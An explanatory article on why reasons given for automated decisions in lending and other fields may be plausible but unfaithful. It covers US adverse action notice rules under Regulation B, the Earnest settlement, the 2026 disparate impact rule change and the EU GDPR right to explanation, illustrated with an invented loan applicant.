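# Explaining automated decisions in lending, medicine and law: what is required, and why a plausible reason may not be the true one

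## What an explanation is for, and when it is true

Lenders, hospitals and courts use software to help decide who gets a loan, which patient needs treatment and which defendant is released before trial. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or that a human makes while relying heavily on the software's output. Laws in the United States and the European Union give some of the people affected a right to reasons, and computer scientists have developed methods for producing reasons when nobody can find them by inspecting the software. Such a reason can satisfy both the lender who sends it and the applicant who reads it, and still be wrong about what led to the decision.

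In an invented case, Marta, who earns $38,000 a year, applies for a loan. The lender turns her down and writes that her income is too low.

The lender had used a model, which is software that uses facts about an applicant to predict whether she will repay. The facts a model uses are called features, and this model has three: income, record of past payments, and university. It awards points for each, and the total is the applicant's score. The lender refuses everyone whose score is below a threshold, in this case 600. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes applying a threshold in this way as the standard step.

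Marta gets the full 200 points for income, as does anyone who earns more than $35,000. She gets 290 out of 300 for her payment record, but only 90 out of 200 for her university, because many of its former students have defaulted on their loans. Her total is 580, and it would be the same if she earned $100,000. Real lenders may have sent letters like hers. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student lender Earnest left some school-based inputs off the list from which its staff chose reasons for refusal. Earnest denies this.

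An interpretable model is one where a person can follow how it reaches each output, such as a points table with three features. Logistic regression is a formula that weighs each feature and combines the results. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, considers it interpretable too, at least for people with some training. A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret.

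If the points table is a trade secret, Marta cannot see why she was refused the loan, but the lender can, so a false reason in the letter is careless or worse. If the lender uses a neural network with hundreds of features, its own staff do not know the reason either. They need a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. They may then send a false reason in good faith.

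### What people do with a reason

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes three aims of an explanation for the person affected, which are to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different result. Two more specific uses, correcting wrong data and exposing discrimination, should be treated separately because each fails in its own way when the reason is false. Understanding the decision is part of all the others, which leaves four practical uses.

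Errors in the data are common enough to matter. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. If the people who type them in get 1% wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>). Suppose Marta's lender has confused her university with another of a similar name. If the letter had given the true reason, it would have led her to the mistake. Instead, it leads her to send payslips, so the lender confirms that she earns $38,000 and the wrong university stays in her file.

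The stated reason, low income, doesn't help Marta contest the decision either. She can argue that $38,000 is enough for the loan she wants, and she may be right, but that has no bearing on her score. She needed to argue that defaults by strangers who attended the same university reveal little about her. She might doubt the stated reason if a colleague with the same pay and payment record got the loan. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, say that an explanation may have to answer why two similar-looking cases ended differently. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research in philosophy and psychology, reports that people who ask for explanations want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Low income can't answer that question for Marta, since her colleague earns the same.

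Wachter and colleagues offer a model sentence for telling applicants what to change: the applicant was denied a loan because her income was £30,000, and with £45,000 she would have been offered one. This is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the input that would have changed the decision. American lawmakers had a similar use in mind when they required lenders to give reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the legislative history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in which lawmakers hoped that refused applicants would learn where their credit status was deficient, with a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". An applicant who is given a false reason learns to change the wrong thing. Marta takes a second job for a year, applies again and scores 580. She would have been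 better off with no reason, because she would not have given up her evenings to a second job.

When explanations are used to detect discrimination, a false one harms more people than the applicant who receives it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a decision is suspect if the decision-maker had access to forbidden information such as race, or to a proxy for it. A university can be a proxy if most of its students come from one ethnic group. Suppose a lender refuses applicants because of the university they attended, but every refusal letter cites income. A regulator who reads a thousand letters will find a thousand people with low incomes, and will miss the pattern that would have appeared if the letters had named the same few universities.

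### Plausible and faithful

Marta's letter is believable because lenders care about income, applicants expect them to, and $38,000 is not a large salary. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on software that processes language, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either one without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least prompt questions, but they suggest that a plausible, unfaithful one may be the "worst-case scenario" there.

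Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlighting, and their results improve, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

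Agreement with the model's outputs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many post hoc methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin notes that the imitation can produce nearly identical outputs from entirely different features. For example, a model may predict rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Because race is correlated with both, an imitation could use race and still match the model well. Marta's letter could have been produced the same way. If graduates of certain universities tend to earn less, an imitation built on income would reproduce most of the lender's decisions but be wrong about the reasons for them.

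Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of case. They do not require perfect faithfulness. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation does not match the model.

A faithful explanation gives the causes of a decision, whereas a justification gives reasons why the decision is right or lawful, whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), reducing child obesity could justify a tax on sugary drinks, but a corrupt finance minister introduces the tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Górski argues that lenders owe borrowers a legal justification as well as a technical account. Whether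 courts owe causes or justifications is a separate dispute.

### Testing a reason by changing the factor

One practical way to check a stated reason is to change the factor it names. If the reason is true, the decision should change, or the score should at least move by a measurable amount. The idea is old in both law and philosophy. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a case about employers who fired workers for being gay or transgender, Justice Gorsuch wrote that the test for "but-for" causes is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the account of the philosopher David Lewis, who called a cause "something that makes a difference". Researchers who study language models use a version of the test called erasure, in which they delete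 the words that an explanation ranks as most important and see whether the output changes.

Someone with access to the lender's model could run the test on Marta's file in a few minutes.

| Change to the file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | Refuse |
| Income of $100,000 | 580 | Refuse |
| Perfect payment record | 590 | Refuse |
| University worth 150 points | 640 | Approve |

Changing Marta's income does not affect her score. Changing her payment record moves the score but does not reverse the decision, while changing her university does reverse it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask that an explanation let an observer tell how far an input was "determinative or influential". Here the university was determinative and the payment record was influential. Marta cannot run these tests herself because she does not have the model.

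A factor can pass the test without being the only cause. Gorsuch's example is a collision that happens because one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn. If either driver had avoided their mistake, there would have been no crash. The harder cases are those where a real cause fails the test.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy and anyone without a job, and an applicant has both problems. Fixing either one alone would not change the decision, so a test that changes one factor at a time would wrongly clear both. Philosophers discuss the same problem using the example of a victim shot by several assassins at once. One remedy is to measure whether a factor is sufficient for the decision as well as whether it is necessary. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) measures necessity by how often the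 output changes when the factor is changed and the rest is kept, and sufficiency by how often the output stays the same when the factor is kept and the rest is changed. For this applicant, the bankruptcy scores zero on necessity and the maximum on sufficiency.

A small model in the same paper shows how far the two can differ. It has three yes-or-no features worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and it outputs yes when the sum is at least 0.5. With all three present, the sum is 0.6. Removing the large feature leaves 0.2 and changes the output to no, so that feature is necessary. It is not sufficient, because alone it gives only 0.4. Removing one small feature leaves 0.5 and the output is still yes, but removing both changes it to no. Anyone who removed the small features one at a time and looked only at the output would conclude that they had no effect.

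Even asking both whether a factor was necessary and whether it was sufficient can fail to identify the cause. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional Old Boys' Club Bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else without checking. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. She would still have been refused if she were a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nor her credit was necessary for the refusal. Both were sufficient, because the bank never lends to women or to people with bad credit. But the bank never looked at Alice's credit, so it cannot be why she was refused. The solution is to hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, and then change her gender. A man who had not failed a check would have got the loan, so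 her gender was the cause.

That repair requires knowledge of the bank's procedure. A second bank might check credit first and only then reject women. At that bank, Alice's credit would be the true reason. But it would approve exactly the same people as the first, so no one could tell the two banks apart by changing inputs and watching decisions.

The test is also of limited use in real life because it changes one feature and holds the others fixed, which people can rarely do. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who needs a higher income and takes a better-paid job. Her length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. Günther and colleagues follow a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to earn a bit more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. By then her age and income will have changed along with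 her balance, and a complicated model may still refuse her. The bank's reason was true of the model when she first applied, but it could still mislead her as advice.

### False, incomplete or vague

Marta's letter was false, because income had no effect on her score above $35,000. But even a true letter can leave out what mattered most. If hers had cited a late payment, which lowered her score by 10 points, the reason would have passed the test but omitted the 110 points she lost on her university. Miller reports that people rarely expect a complete cause and are content with one or two selected ones, so an explanation can leave out some causes, but it should include the main one. Advice about the easiest route to approval can easily omit it. If the cut-off had been 590, clearing up the late payment would have got Marta the loan, and she would never have learned that her university counted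 most against her. Barocas and colleagues raise this worry about counterfactual explanations in general, which can give useful guidance and yet leave an applicant unaware of "crucial marks against her".

Other reasons are too vague for the applicant to test. Barocas and colleagues contrast a standard phrase from American refusal notices, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", with a counterfactual stating that $5,000 more would have secured approval. The official interpretation of the American rules even lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The letter to Marta is false, and it is also too vague to test because it names no figure. If she gets a raise to $45,000 and is refused again, the lender can repeat that her income is too low, and her experience won't contradict either letter. If the lender had promised approval at $45,000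 in the first letter, the second refusal would give her good reason to doubt that letter.

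## Loan refusals: the notice of reasons in United States law

Marta's letter would break American law because it is false, though the law is more lenient about its vagueness. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave people a right to learn why a lender had turned them down. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took over from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011. The CFPB publishes the regulation with an official commentary that settles many practical points.

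### Who must give reasons, and when

A lender must give reasons after an adverse action, which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. The message it sends is called an adverse action notice. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the section of Regulation B on these notices, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. If the lender makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, and the applicant doesn't accept it, the lender has 90 days from the counteroffer.

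A lender must normally give a consumer the notice in writing, but the notice need not contain the reasons. The lender may instead tell the applicant that she has a right to them, in which case she gets them only if she asks within 60 days. The lender then has 30 days to answer, so an applicant who hears on day 30 and asks on day 90 could wait until day 120.

Some applicants get less than this. A business with revenue above $1 million a year gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its notices and reasons orally. When two people apply together, the lender has to notify only one of them. But a lender that refuses an application with missing information can't give "incomplete application" as the reason if the application contained enough data for a decision.

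A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, often applies to the same refusal. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the applicant's credit report. These factors explain the score, but Regulation B requires the lender to explain its decision. For example, a lender might refuse someone with a good score because she started her job last month. The commentary therefore does not accept a list of key factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires landlords, employers and insurers who act on a consumer report to give notices, as the CFPB noted in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which it has since withdrawn.

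### What counts as a reason

The notice must give specific reasons, including the principal reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, a lender can't merely cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant's score was too low. "You scored 580 and needed 600" would be a true explanation of why Marta was refused, but not a lawful one, because it omits the factors that produced the score.

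The commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requirement of faithfulness is much older than the research on explaining models. In the commentary's example, if "age of automobile" was a reason for the refusal, the lender must say so and cannot substitute a more plausible reason, even if the applicant cannot see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan.

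The lender must also disclose every factor that was a principal reason. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the commentary states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Four reasons will usually explain most of a refusal based on a scorecard with a dozen factors. But a model with hundreds of features may deduct a few points for each of 60 of them, so that any four explain little of the refusal. Neither the regulation nor the commentary specifies how much a factor must contribute to count as a principal reason.

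Lenders also have no duty to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, though they must name it. A lawful letter to Marta could give "university attended" as its only explanation. That would let her notice if the lender had the wrong university on file. She would not learn that the trouble was other students' defaults, how many points she lost, or what would have got her the loan.

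The commentary is stricter about procedure. If a loan officer decides by judgment, the reasons must relate to the factors that the officer actually reviewed. If an application goes through a scoring system and then to an officer, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If that stage was the officer's review, the reasons must come from the review even if the scoring system considered the same factors. If the score falls in a gray band between approval and refusal, and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose it.

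The fictional Old Boys' Club Bank rejects women without looking at their credit. Under these rules, it cannot give Alice's bad credit as its reason for refusing her, because nobody reviewed it. Its letter would have to say that it refused her for being a woman, which would be an admission of discrimination. The bank that checks credit first should tell Alice that it refused her because of her credit. Because the two banks make identical decisions, a regulator needs records of how each bank reached them to check whether the letters are true.

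### Two lawful answers from one scorecard

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where she falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose a lender's scorecard has three factors, and an applicant scores 10 for credit history, 20 for card use and 30 for income.

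| | Credit history | Card use | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 28 | 36 | 89 |
| Her shortfall against them | **15** | 8 | 6 | 29 |
| Average of all applicants | 18 | 35 | 33 | 86 |
| Her shortfall against them | 8 | **15** | 3 | 26 |

Her main problem is credit history when she is compared with people who barely passed, but card use when compared with all applicants. Her file and the scorecard are the same in both comparisons, and a lender that gives a single reason could lawfully give either.

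The two methods disagree in this example because people who just passed have better histories than the average applicant but worse card use. A lender that gives two reasons would name the same pair under both methods. With 20 factors and room for four reasons, however, the lists could differ in content as well as order.

Each answer describes a comparison correctly, but it is harder to say whether it explains the refusal correctly, because neither method checks what would have changed the decision. Suppose the passing mark is 88. If the applicant raises her points for credit history to 25, the average of those who just passed, her total is 75 and she still fails. The same happens if she instead raises her points for card use to 35, the average of all applicants. If she does both, her total is 90 and she passes. A letter that names only one of the two factors is lawful and accurate but incomplete,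 and an applicant who spends a year improving that factor may be refused again.

The comparison with those who just passed seems more useful to an applicant who wants to know how to get approved, because everyone in that group passed. But the lender chooses the comparison, and the applicant has no right to know which one it used. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of these two. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning a certain factor could compute both lists and adopt the method that ranks it lower. The ban on leaving out a principal reason does little to prevent this, because which reasons are principal depends on the method.

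The methods do rule out plainly false reasons. Marta has the full 200 points for income, so she cannot fall below any group's average there. Suppose people who just pass at her lender average 190 points for income, 270 for payment record and 145 for university. She is then 10 points ahead on income, 20 ahead on payment record and 55 behind on university. Under the method that uses those averages, her lender could have given only one reason, her university, which was the true one.

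### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Both methods require a point value for each factor. A neural network does not assign points to factors, so a lender that uses one must first estimate how much each feature contributed to the output with a separate technique, such as Shapley values, and this estimate may be wrong.

The CFPB rejected that idea in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), a statement to everyone who enforces consumer finance law about how the agency reads it. The agency concluded that lenders must provide specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying any, and that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defense. On this reading, a lender may use a model for credit decisions only if it can state accurate reasons for them.

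In a note to the circular, the CFPB pointed out that post hoc explanation methods only approximate a model. It wrote that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models", but did not describe a test for doing so. This is a serious gap, because an approximation can match the model's decisions while using the wrong features.

Regulation B includes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. In September 2023, the CFPB told lenders in Circular 2023-03 that ticking the closest reason on the list is not enough if it is not the real one. They must change the list or write the real reason in the space. For example, a lender that considers references only from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not the broader "insufficient credit references" that appears on the form.

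Another example in the circular is close to Marta's case. An algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, and the lender writes "insufficient projected income". The lender may sincerely believe that profession matters because it predicts income. The CFPB still thought the letter would probably break the law, because the model scored her profession and the lender gave a different reason. It took a similar view of lenders that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too broad a reason, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought. The agency cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit for behavior that included shopping at pawn shops and nightclubs.

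These examples are in some tension with the rule that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted. The two are compatible if "specific" refers to what the factor was and the exemption covers its effect. The lender must then tell a customer that her pawn shop purchases counted against her, but not why. The difference between "purchasing history" and "purchases at pawn shops" is still one of degree, which may be why the CFPB wrote "likely" so often.

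Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's summary for small businesses, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), reports that they were among 67 documents withdrawn and that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The CFPB had adopted a general policy against issuing guidance. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

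The duty to give accurate reasons survives because it never came from the circulars. Circular 2023-03 stated that such documents impose no legal requirements of their own. The requirement to describe the factors "actually considered or scored" and the warning against ticking the closest reason on the form both come from the commentary. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the current commentary on these notices, still contains this wording and has no exception for complicated models.

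Lenders now have more room to argue about details. If a lender writes "insufficient projected income" when its model penalized the applicant's profession, the text of the commentary still counts against it, but there is no longer a published statement from the regulator that such a letter would probably be unlawful. The regulation has no direct counterpart to the note on validating post hoc explanations. The closest requirement is that other methods produce results substantially similar to those of the two methods for scorecards, and it is unclear how anyone would check this for a model that doesn't assign points.

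### The Earnest settlement

State attorneys general, as well as the CFPB, can enforce federal consumer finance law. In July 2025, two months after the withdrawal, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest, which agreed to pay $2.5 million. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing, so no court has weighed the evidence. The settlement document is still useful because it describes in detail how false reasons can get into letters without anyone intending to lie.

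According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest employees who declined an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used the default rate of an applicant's school, the school's rank and the type of degree, but various versions of the menu omitted at least one of these. The office alleged that employees picked another reason when the real one was missing. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB had warned against doing the same with a paper checklist.

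Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. Sometimes it failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to work out the reason for the underwriting model's refusal "without insight as to why the model declined the application". Earnest could have fixed the missing menu items by adding three lines to a list, but a longer menu would not have helped here, because the employee did not know the true reason.

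The office also alleged that until 2018 Earnest's underwriters could in practice override the models on approval and price, with no written policy on exceptions and no practice for recording them. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. Under the commentary, when an underwriter turns down an applicant, the lender should tell the applicant which factors the underwriter actually reviewed. Without a record of those factors, no one can later check whether the letter gave the true reasons.

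The settlement binds only Earnest, but it requires more of the company than either circular required of lenders in general. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting, though the settlement does not define "interpretable". It must be able to validate the accuracy of each reason on every notice, document its algorithmic decisions and keep the records for four years. With the inputs, the model's prediction and the outcome on file, an investigator could rerun an old application with one factor changed, as in the test on Marta's file. The settlement is evidence of how errors in the letters could happen, but it is little evidence of how common they are, because it does not give the number of inaccurate letters.

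### Looking for discrimination in the notices

One of the features missing from the menu, the cohort default rate, was also central to a discrimination claim. This U.S. Department of Education figure is the average rate at which an institution's borrowers default on their loans. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used it until September 2017. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that its use made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized, both in approvals and in loan terms. Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the rate or the school's rank in any model.

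The office did not have to show that Earnest wanted this result. Lawyers use the term "disparate impact", or "the effects test", for liability based on unequal effects without intent. The Supreme Court recognized it in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Regulation B referred to it from 1977. Under this test, a lending practice that harms a protected group is unlawful if the lender has no legitimate rationale for it, or if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

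On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes the test from Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, quotes the new text. It says the Act does not prohibit practices that are neutral on their face, unless a lender deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic to favor or harm people on that ground. A lender that uses universities to exclude Black applicants still breaks the law, but one that uses them because they predict default no longer violates Regulation B, even if it excludes many more Black applicants as a result. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programs for disadvantaged groups. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*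 (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

The legal dispute is over the meaning of the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that the best reading covers only intentional discrimination, so it need not consider the Act's purpose. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs answer that the Supreme Court applied the effects test to similar language in *Griggs*, and that a Senate report cited *Griggs* when Congress rewrote the Act in 1976. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. These bills are weaker evidence than the Senate report, since a bill can fail for many reasons. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, counters that the Act lacks the wording that usually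 supports disparate impact, and expects the case to reach a Supreme Court that may well agree with the CFPB.

The rule has been in effect since 21 July 2026. The plaintiffs sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., on 27 May but did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which could have kept the old text in place during the case. The court's schedule for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027. The plaintiffs may also have trouble showing standing, a concrete injury that entitles them to sue. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that a court dismissed an earlier case by the Alliance on this ground in 2018. Two of the other plaintiffs are companies that help lenders test for discrimination, and they claim to have lost work since the rule, which is a more ordinary kind of injury. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups, represented by the National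 Consumer Law Center, filed a second suit in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

This changes what an investigator can do with an adverse action notice, though not what a lender must put in one. In 1976 the Senate described the notice requirement as "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the purpose of preventing discrimination. The requirement was meant partly to deter, because lenders who know they must explain a refusal have reason to avoid refusals they would be ashamed to explain. It can still deter a lender like the Old Boys' Club Bank, at least if the bank is afraid to lie about its reasons.

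The detection of discrimination has suffered more. Suppose Marta's lender starts giving the true reasons in its letters, and a regulator finds the same few universities cited in a thousand of them. The regulator then obtains data on race and finds that the policy mainly affects Black applicants. Before July 2026, this would have started a case under Regulation B, and the lender might have had to justify its use of the feature. Now the regulator also needs evidence that the lender chose or applied the feature to disadvantage those applicants. The letters won't provide that evidence, because a lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counts. Investigators would have to look for intent in internal messages and records of how the lender built its model.

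State law may fill some of the gap. Massachusetts sued Earnest under its own consumer protection statute. It argued that using the default-rate variable violated the federal Act, which is harder to maintain under the new rule, and that it was also an unfair practice in itself. The claims about inaccurate letters depend on neither argument. In September 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reported that 14 state attorneys general had issued guidance promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey has had its own disparate impact rules since late 2025, but *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop them.

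## General rights to an explanation in the European Union and American states

Regulation B covers credit, so an employer that used the same points table to reject Marta for a job would not have owed her an adverse action notice under it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers nearly every organisation that uses information about people, so its rules on automated decisions apply to hiring, insurance and phone contracts as well as loans. Its wording is vaguer than Regulation B's, and lawyers argued for years about whether it gives anyone a right to an explanation.

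### The articles and the dispute about them

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still let software decide alone if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person state their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

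Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell a person that it makes automated decisions and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the consequences it envisages. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from her directly, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for example from a credit agency. Article 15 lets her request the same information later, and the company normally has a month to answer. Unlike an American lender, the company has no duty under these articles to send reasons with each refusal.

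Recital 71 of the GDPR, one of the law's introductory paragraphs, lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards for people affected by automated decisions. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no rights by itself.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) based their case on this gap. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted an explanation in the binding text and that the final version left it in the recital. They also argued that a company can only describe how its system works in general under Articles 13 and 14, because it must provide the information around the time it obtains the data, when it may not have decided anything yet. Article 15 uses the same words, so in their view it requires the same general description, even when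 the person asks after a refusal.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it, and that she needs it to exercise her other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be neatly separated from explaining its decisions. Someone with Marta's file and a full description of the points table can work out why she scored 580.

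The argument from drafting history is hard to dismiss, since legislators who wanted a right to an explanation could have put one in Article 22. But a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. If the general description is enough, Marta's lender could tell her only that it considers income, payment record and university, without saying which of them led it to refuse her the loan.

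### When a credit score is itself a decision

A company could also try to avoid these rules by splitting the decision between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores and sells them to banks. It argued that only the banks made decisions. A bank that receives only a score can't explain how SCHUFA calculated it, so if this argument had succeeded, a refused applicant would have had nobody to ask.

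The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the last word on the meaning of EU law, closed this gap in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a barristers' commentary, notes that the Court relied on the fact that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A loan officer who merely signs off on the score therefore doesn't take the decision outside Article 22, but the article may not apply if the officer weighs the score against other evidence and often departs from it.

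The ruling settled who must provide the information but not how much they must provide. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, identifies this as the question left for the next case.

### The refused phone contract

That case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract costing €10 a month with a customer identified as CK. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK was not creditworthy enough. The facts below come from the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

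CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company had told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected everything else. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that what the company had told CK did not let her understand how the score had come about.

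That ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged this decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which then had to work out what the company still had to give her.

The Vienna court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK might be false as well as insufficient. The score the company disclosed rated her credit standing as very good, but the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. This conflict gave CK a reason to doubt the explanation. She would have had no such reason if the company had sent her an equally inaccurate explanation with a low score.

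The same data could produce both results, as an invented example shows. Suppose CK scores 90 out of 100 for her age, 85 for the time she has lived at her address and 20 for the address itself, and the pass mark is 50. With equal weights she scores 65 and passes. If the assessment for the phone company puts 70% of the weight on the address and 15% on each of the other two, she scores about 40 and fails. A letter that mentions equal weights would then describe a real calculation, but not the one used for the phone company. The judgment does not establish that this happened.

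The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what information CK needed. The expert listed the data that the company had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. From the last item, Marta would have learned that every income above $35,000 earns the same points. The expert also said CK needed a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all this.

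### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result. The court relied mainly on the article's purpose, reasoning that people who don't understand why a decision was made can't effectively state their view of it or contest it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument.

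The Court also compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words stress usefulness, the Romanian word stresses relevance, and the Spanish and Polish words stress importance. In English and German, the word can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. Since all the versions are equally binding, the Court treated these senses as complementary. An explanation would therefore need to be easy to follow and include everything that matters.

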